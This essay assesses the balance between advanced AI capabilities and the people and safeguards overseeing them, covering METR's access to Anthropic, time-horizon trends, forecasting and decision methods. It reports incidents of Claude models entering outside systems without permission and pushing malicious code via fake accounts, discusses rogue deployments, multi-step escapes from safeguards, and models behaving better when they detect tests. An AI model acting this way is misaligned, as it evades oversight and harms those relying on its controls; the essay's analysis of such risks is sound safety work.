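This pairing suits misuse by criminals better than loss of control. It assumes that the attacker starts outside, whereas companies deliberately give AI agents passwords, computers and permission to change code. It also assumes that the attacker intends harm, but a large part of assessing an AI agent is finding out whether it wants anything harmful.

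### Developers and overseers

An assessor could instead compare the companies that build advanced AI with the people who check them. The 2023 essay's questions suit this comparison well because both sides are organisations with staff, money and habits.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is one of the most active of the few overseers. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk, as Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The month before, Anthropic had been able to edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1.

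Developers still control most of the evidence. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers, like historians of Marshall's Office, are left with conclusions that they cannot check because the evidence is secret.

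Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each company could withdraw silently. METR is open about having left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and about having tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is understandable because METR depends on their cooperation, but the purpose of a net assessment is to compare rivals.

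Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to the company and has too few people, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its access is useless. In August 2026, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search of about 141,000 records had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into an outside system without permission. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

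On this evidence, developers have far more staff and information than overseers, though the gap narrowed at Anthropic during 2026. But this comparison leaves out the AI itself. A company could give excellent inspectors access to every file and still lose control because nobody knew how to find a hidden fault, while one that refused all inspection could be safe for now because its models were weak. The comparison therefore helps to judge whether anyone would notice a danger in time, but is of little use for judging how large the danger is.

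### What models can do and what safeguards can contain

The most direct comparison is between the abilities of AI models and the safeguards around them, such as limits on what an agent can reach and monitors that look for bad behaviour. METR made a similar comparison in its report on the four companies, assessing whether their own AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Means are the agents' abilities, and opportunity depends on the safeguards. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

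Abilities are the easier half to measure. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model that succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours, even if it finishes those tasks in minutes.

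The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

No similar figure exists for safeguards, so an assessor has to weigh them by judgment. METR did this in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models whose aims differ from what people intend) was unlikely. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They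 called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed it, but did not remove anything. Anthropic's own claims also suggest that the safeguards are the weaker part of the argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", but says only that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

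METR's conclusion is a comparative diagnosis, and the reason METR gives for it matters as much as the word "low". Suppose a farmer keeps a calf behind a weak fence. The neighbour's vegetables are safe because the calf is small, but they will be in danger when it grows into a bull, even if the fence stays the same. If a strong fence had been protecting them, the animal's growth would matter much less. Similarly, a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve, unless safeguards or training improve enough to make up for it.

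How long such a diagnosis stays valid depends on how fast both models and safeguards improve. Suppose a company's safeguards can contain models with time horizons of up to 200 hours, a limit invented for illustration. At the current rate, models would go from 27 hours to 200 in about ten months. Even if better safeguards doubled the limit every year, models would pass it in about fifteen months. Nobody can yet do this calculation with real figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to measure how well automated monitors work and how their effectiveness scales, which might eventually supply some of those figures.

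An assessor can still give rough answers to Marshall's four questions, at least for the middle of 2026. There was a problem, because agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations. The problem was probably not yet large enough to cause a catastrophe. It was getting worse, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The main cause seems to be that models are improving faster than companies can show that their safeguards work.

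### From the trend to a forecast

"Time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months" is a statement about the past. If the same rate continues for another year, time horizons will double about 3.3 more times, a tenfold increase, and the best public models will reach some 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by November 2027. This is a conditional forecast. An analyst who drops the condition is predicting what will happen by a certain date, and needs reasons to think that the rate will hold.

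The rate has increased so far. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, at which 27 hours would grow to only about 90 in a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, a little over four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR's November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

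*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly such forecasts can change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February METR estimated that a new model had already reached 12 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but the new tasks are different and harder, so her March guess may have been less wrong than it looks. Someone who planned around either guess would still have had to change plans within the year, while the diagnosis that abilities were rising quickly was correct throughout.

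Even a large error in the level of the time horizons would have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation. At the current rate, an error of that size in the horizons changes the date when models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

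### Is the time horizon the right measure?

The shipping tonnage figures that Watts examined were accurate but did not show who was winning in the Atlantic. The time horizon could mislead in a similar way. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. METR found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR (2026) reported in June that agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks.

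Equal multiples of a time horizon may also not represent equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Without such a unit, nobody can tell whether going from 27 hours to 270 will be a larger or smaller improvement than the last tenfold increase.

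The ability to do long software tasks may also be the wrong ability to track when judging the risk of losing control. A model that could deceive a monitor for ten minutes might be harder to contain than one that could write good software for a month.

Official reports do not solve this problem if they rely on the same figures. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research on AI's abilities and risks, uses METR's chart as a key reference, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. An official who reads both the report and the chart may think that two independent sources agree, even though both rely on the same measurement on this point.

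### A balance that changes within months

Marshall could look a few years ahead because military budgets and the Soviet fleet changed slowly. AI models change much faster. METR's October review assessed the risk as of July. At the current rate, time horizons would have grown by more than 80 per cent in those three months.

An assessor also cannot extend the trend over the periods that the Office studied. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for twenty years, models would be doing tasks that take a person over twenty million times the age of the universe. Either the trend or the meaning of the measure has to change long before then. Cotra suspects that the measure will break down once tasks take several weeks, because people usually divide such projects into shorter pieces. A model that could manage each piece might then be able to complete projects of almost any length.

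Some parts of the problem change slowly, including laws, power stations and the habits of large companies. An assessor could study those over years and repeat the comparison of abilities and safeguards every few months. METR tentatively planned its second industry-wide assessment for late 2026, about nine months after the first. Even a nine-month gap may be too long, because time horizons grow almost sixfold in that time at the current rate.

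Change could also be abrupt. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in a row to escape its safeguards. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it escapes in about 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it escapes in about 35 per cent of attempts, and at 98 per cent, in about 82 per cent. Steady improvement at each step turns an unlikely escape into a probable one over perhaps two generations of models.

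AI may also be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risks from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

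### Tests that stop working

To conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous, an assessor has to know what it *cannot* do, but most tests are better at showing what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the model that reached 12 hours in February, the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

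Harder tests are expensive because somebody has to time people on them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours requires 2,700 hours of skilled work. If the tasks take 270 hours, the total is 27,000 hours, more than thirteen years of one person's working time. Hiring more people would get the work done sooner, but the team would still have to pay for all of those hours. As AI improves, the diagnosis that its abilities are limited therefore becomes harder to support and more likely to be wrong.

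Models may also detect that they are being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the UK exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary runs but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2 per cent of test runs. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary runs but detects 95 per cent of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent, and the successor will wrongly appear four times safer.

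A Soviet admiral could also hide ships or stage displays for foreign observers, but American analysts had other evidence, such as what the shipyards had built. An assessor of AI can look for similar evidence in records of a model's ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Overseers therefore have good reason to want access to those records.

### An outcome with no past cases

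Military assessors could study hundreds of battles, even though no two great powers had fought a nuclear war. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, so an assessor has no past cases to learn the warning signs from. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one were 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for three years would still be 73 per cent.

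Small failures are more informative. Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, and an AI company can likewise examine how far the agent got in each incident, what stopped it and how long people took to notice. If agents get further each year before anyone stops them, the balance is shifting away from human control, even if nothing terrible has happened yet.

A company can also plant examples of bad behaviour in its records and count how many its monitors find. If they find 95 of 100, the company has good evidence that they usually catch the kinds of behaviour its staff thought to plant, but much less evidence that they would catch a method a more capable model might invent.

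## Does a decision-maker need a forecast as well?

An official who accepts that AI models are improving faster than the safeguards around them still has to decide what to pay for. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $5 billion and would halve the loss from an accident with an AI system that nobody could stop, from $200 billion to $100 billion. The safeguard breaks even if the chance of the accident is 5 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent, it saves $2 billion on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 10 per cent, it saves $10 billion on average, twice what it costs.

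To choose, the official also needs a rough forecast of whether the chance is above or below 5 per cent. The diagnosis that safeguards are falling behind is not enough, because it would be true whether the chance had risen from 0.5 per cent to 2 or from 5 per cent to 10.

If the safeguard cost $0.5 billion, it would break even at 0.5 per cent. Advisers whose estimates ran from 1 to 20 per cent would then all recommend buying it, and the official would not need to know which of them was right. If it cost $5 billion, it would break even at 5 per cent, and the advisers would disagree about whether to buy it.

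The diagnosis matters more for the assumption that the safeguard would halve the loss. If agents escape because monitors miss what they do, better monitors could help a great deal. If they escape because staff ignore the alarms, better monitors might reduce the loss by only a tenth. The safeguard would then save $20 billion in an accident and, at a price of $5 billion, break even at a 25 per cent chance of an accident. An official with a good forecast could still easily buy the wrong safeguard if the diagnosis was bad.

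### What numbers make possible

In 1973, the year he commissioned the first national net assessment, Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future". He wished somebody would give him the betting odds, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. None of Marshall's four questions was about odds.

A forecast given as a probability can be scored against what happens, but an adviser who speaks of "a serious chance" gives no number to score. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. If such events happen 80 per cent of the time, the forecaster averages 0.16, which shows some skill, since always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25.

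Forecasters can also convey more of what they know with numbers than with words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the few broad categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely". The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the extra precision in the originals had reflected real knowledge.

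A decision-maker can use scores to judge which forecasters to trust, including machines. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The summer result is a statistical tie, since luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on another test, ForecastBench, by July. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete.

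An official may soon be able to get good forecasts on thousands of questions for very little money. But a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points a question, and nobody would have known which ten to use without the scores.

### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that forecasting works for many questions, but not for existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can justify to those people. They consider three ways to justify such a probability.

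An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20 per cent if it chose a different group. There is no comparable group of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

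Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits Earth, even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and have a theory of how frequency falls as size increases. AI risk depends on inventions and on what governments do, and no one has a theory of these that is nearly as good.

That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more.

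Estimates in 2026 were no closer together. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Dozens of current and former American officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Some of the spread comes from asking different questions, since people could lose control of AI and still survive.

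An official cannot fix this by averaging the forecasts. Suppose three advisers put the chance of the $200 billion accident at 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent. The $5 billion safeguard looks like a waste of money at the middle estimate of 1 per cent, but well worth buying at the average of 7 per cent. If the official thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure, though it depends almost entirely on the most worried adviser. If that adviser's estimate fell to 10 per cent, the average would drop to 3.7 per cent and the decision would change. The same problem arises within a single forecaster's calculation. In an older essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates allowed for wide uncertainty about each step towards a catastrophe and got a best estimate of 1.6 per cent, while the contest Bates had entered treated 7 to 35 per cent as the normal range.

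Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that an official can't simply trust the forecaster with the best record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

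Those numbers are so large mainly because only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster correctly gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of them happened. So if none did, we could be fairly sure the estimates were too high. Such a test could detect an exaggerated fear of rare events, but it would be harder to find 300 unrelated events that resemble losing control of AI closely enough for the result to matter.

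Narayanan and Kapoor also think numbers communicate badly. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned how much risk she thought was compatible with optimism.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, the podcast Doom Debates (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and needs no list of past cases. That description of Bayesian probability is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to such probabilities. They object to using them to justify costly laws, and the podcast does not explain why people who do not share a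 forecaster's belief should pay for those laws.

Aryeh Englander raised a more damaging objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They might reply that people can judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing its size, as with seat belts. That is reasonable for seat belts because there is evidence from a great many crashes, but there is no such record for restrictions on AI.

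They also put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A reader can share this principle about liberty, but a decision based on it still implies a forecast. An official who turns down the $5 billion safeguard because the evidence is poor is acting as though the chance of the accident were below 5 per cent.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. The claim about decades is itself a forecast, but of a kind they had always accepted, because people can check it by watching the economy.

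### When forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published the scenario, but their median dates, which were as likely to be too early as too late, were later.

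Daniel Kokotajlo's AI forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In the spring of 2026, his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had changed little and that it felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

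Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

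A large revision does not by itself show that a forecaster is unreliable. Suppose someone gives each of 100 events a 20 per cent chance. If the forecasts are good, about 20 of the events will happen. The forecaster may later learn something and raise a probability to 80 per cent, but this should happen for no more than 25 of the events. If it happened for 50, about 40 events would have to occur instead of 20. A forecaster who makes such large revisions for most events therefore had the wrong probabilities to begin with.

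The main cause of this revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own work. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's work was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 per cent. A forecaster should lose some faith in a model when something that unlikely happens, and they did. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

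The estimate is less solid than the revision it caused. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how METR reached it. METR combined Anthropic's results on many tests into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR prefaced its figure for AI's share of the speed-up, about 80 per cent, with "we guess", and the public report omits the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

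If the speed-up is 1.9 and AI's own work accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI contributes about 0.7, which gives Lifland and colleagues' 1.7. If the speed-up is only 1.1, AI contributes less than 0.1, and nothing surprising has happened. The forecasters were right to respond to METR's report, but a reader who cannot see the missing evidence has reason to change their view less than the forecasters did.

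An official who relies on a forecast may lose time when it is revised, even if the revision is justified. Suppose a safeguard takes eighteen months to build. An official who read the August forecast could have planned to start in early 2027 and finish in mid-2028, before Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman researcher. Under the November forecast, finishing then would be too late. A diagnosis that safeguards were falling behind would have been right in both months, but the official could not have used it to decide when to start.

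### From short questions to catastrophe

*AI 2027* contained many numerical forecasts that people could check, so there is a partial record of their accuracy. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected test scores and the building of data centres. AI's speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17 per cent of the predicted figure. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the same kind of speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Scoring a forecast therefore requires judgment about which measures matter, just as comparing navies does.

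Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

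These results test fairly directly whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. The superforecasters had earned their name on questions about elections, wars and treaties. Their skill did not carry over well to the speed of AI, which is much closer to ordinary forecasting than human extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if officials used any estimates of extinction, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Applying the same preference to the speed of AI would have made officials' expectations less accurate.

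AI experts may be right about the pace of progress and still be wrong about the danger. Someone can correctly predict that a car will be very fast without knowing anything about how often it will crash. But forecasters think that speed and danger are connected. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey in May and June 2026 that asked the institute's panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

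An error about the speed of progress changes the estimated risk of catastrophe. If progress can only be slow, with a 2 per cent risk, or rapid, with a 10 per cent risk, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance should put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent. One who gives it a 60 per cent chance should say 6.8 per cent. The difference comes entirely from their forecasts of speed, which everyone can check by 2030. Nobody has tested the 2 and 10 per cent figures, though, and no number of correct answers about mathematics problems would test them.

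### Choosing without a single probability

Since nobody knows the probability, an official could look for a choice that does fairly well whatever it is. Three RAND analysts, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, set out this approach, called robust decision-making, in a book on long-term policy. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), they thought the question "What will the future bring?" was unanswerable and asked instead which actions taken now would serve people well across many futures. Popper's *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022) proposes a way to make national security policy on this basis.

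The analyst lists the possible choices and the uncertain facts, then works out how each choice would do under many combinations of those facts. The analyst then looks for the conditions in which a promising choice fails, and can either change the choice to prevent the failure or ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

In the safeguard example, the official is unsure how likely the accident is and how much of the loss the safeguard would prevent. The table shows the average saving, in billions of dollars, for nine combinations of these two quantities.

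| Chance of the accident | Prevents 10% of the loss | Prevents 30% | Prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

A safeguard that costs $0.5 billion is worth buying in eight of the nine cases. The exception is when the accident is unlikely and the safeguard is also poor, and then the official wastes $0.3 billion. At $5 billion, it is worth buying in only two cases. The cheap safeguard is the robust choice, and the official can buy it without settling the argument between the advisers.

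The nine cases are not equally likely, so being worthwhile in eight of them does not give the cheap safeguard an eight-in-nine chance of being worthwhile. If the analyst added a row for a chance of 0.01 per cent, neither safeguard would be worth its price in any of that row's cases. An analyst who leaves the row out is in effect judging that such a low chance is not worth considering. The method therefore still depends on some judgment about probabilities, but a much rougher one than a forecast requires.

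The official could also spend the $5 billion in stages. Most of it might go on construction, and only $0.3 billion on designs and permits. Paying for those now would let the official start building as soon as the danger looked greater, and would waste little if it never did. This works only if a clear warning comes early enough to leave time to build, and loss of control could come abruptly.

Robust decision-making helps least when every choice does badly in some plausible future. Suppose a one-year international pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion in delayed benefits and prevent half the damage from a catastrophe that would otherwise cost $50 trillion. The pause is then worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above 4 per cent. If estimates run from 0.4 to 10 per cent, either pausing or not pausing could be a huge mistake. A cheaper, partial pause might achieve nothing if a rival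 carried on. The official therefore still has to judge whether the chance is above 4 per cent, although robust decision-making was supposed to avoid that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is close to robust decision-making. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". But the second condition is very strict. If the risk is negligible, even the $0.5 billion safeguard saves almost nothing, so they would have to reject it unless it had another use, such as stopping ordinary data theft. Englander suggested adding that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

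### Attaching forecasts to a diagnosis

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine imagined futures with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Scenario writers usually think there are too many possible futures to give any a probability, while forecasters want odds on everything but have to ask narrow questions to get them. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing several scenarios, then finding groups of short-term questions whose answers would give policymakers early and "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge". Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, quotes this passage and sells such services.

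RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a team agrees on a topic with the officials who will use the work, then writes scenarios. It breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work. From the signals it writes questions with clear answers, and it keeps the questions whose answers would be most informative to officials. Forecasters then give probabilities. When a result is surprising, the team revises the scenarios and briefs the officials again.

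A net assessor could begin with a diagnosis instead of scenarios. The diagnosis might be that safeguards are falling behind because monitors miss too much of what AI agents do. The obvious indicator is the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch. Forecasters might then put the chance of the $200 billion accident over the following years at 8 per cent if this share is below 90 per cent in June 2027, and at 2 per cent otherwise.

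If they now think there is a 40 per cent chance that the share will be below 90 per cent, the overall chance of the accident is 4.4 per cent, and the official should not yet buy the $5 billion safeguard. If new results raise that 40 per cent to 60 per cent, the overall chance becomes 5.6 per cent and the official should buy it. The official can use the diagnosis to decide what to watch and what kind of safeguard to consider, and the forecasts to decide when to buy it.

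In June 2027, anyone will be able to check the share and score the forecast of it. The 8 and 2 per cent will still be almost as hard to check as before. Smaller accidents could help, as small asteroids help astronomers. If forecasters also predicted how many accidents would cost over $10 million and over $100 million, a few years of results would show whether they exaggerate. Unlike asteroids, however, AI systems become more capable, and a more capable system might cause a kind of accident unlike any smaller accident before it.

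The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has attached some checkable forecasts to its scenarios. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 and $35 billion for 2028. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are $31 billion and $50 billion. The actual losses reported will be known well before 2030 and will give some evidence about which scenario is more accurate.

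| | Diagnosis | Forecast | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | How things stand, how they have changed and why | Past results or trends, and reasons to expect them to continue | Both, plus indicators that somebody measures regularly |
| Scoring | Others can check the parts, but rarely the whole | Quick for short questions, late or impossible for catastrophes | Quick for the indicators, still poor for the catastrophe |
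| Use in decisions | Shows what to fix, but not how much to pay | Shows whether a known remedy is worth its price | Shows what to fix and when to pay for it |
| Ease of evasion | Easy, because "falling behind" fits many outcomes | Hard if the question is exact, easier if it has a loose condition | Hard on the scored questions, but the assessor may pick convenient ones |

Forecasts also leave some room for evasion. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, and the same post urges the industry to pause. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher and one company has delayed one model by three months, the forecasters could say the condition was not met. They could prevent this by stating now how long a delay would count as substantial.

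Making a question exact can cause it to miss what a decision-maker needs to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. An official who followed only how the question resolved would have missed the kind of government intervention it was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem in a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96 per cent, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which is weak evidence of whether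 AI can replace workers.

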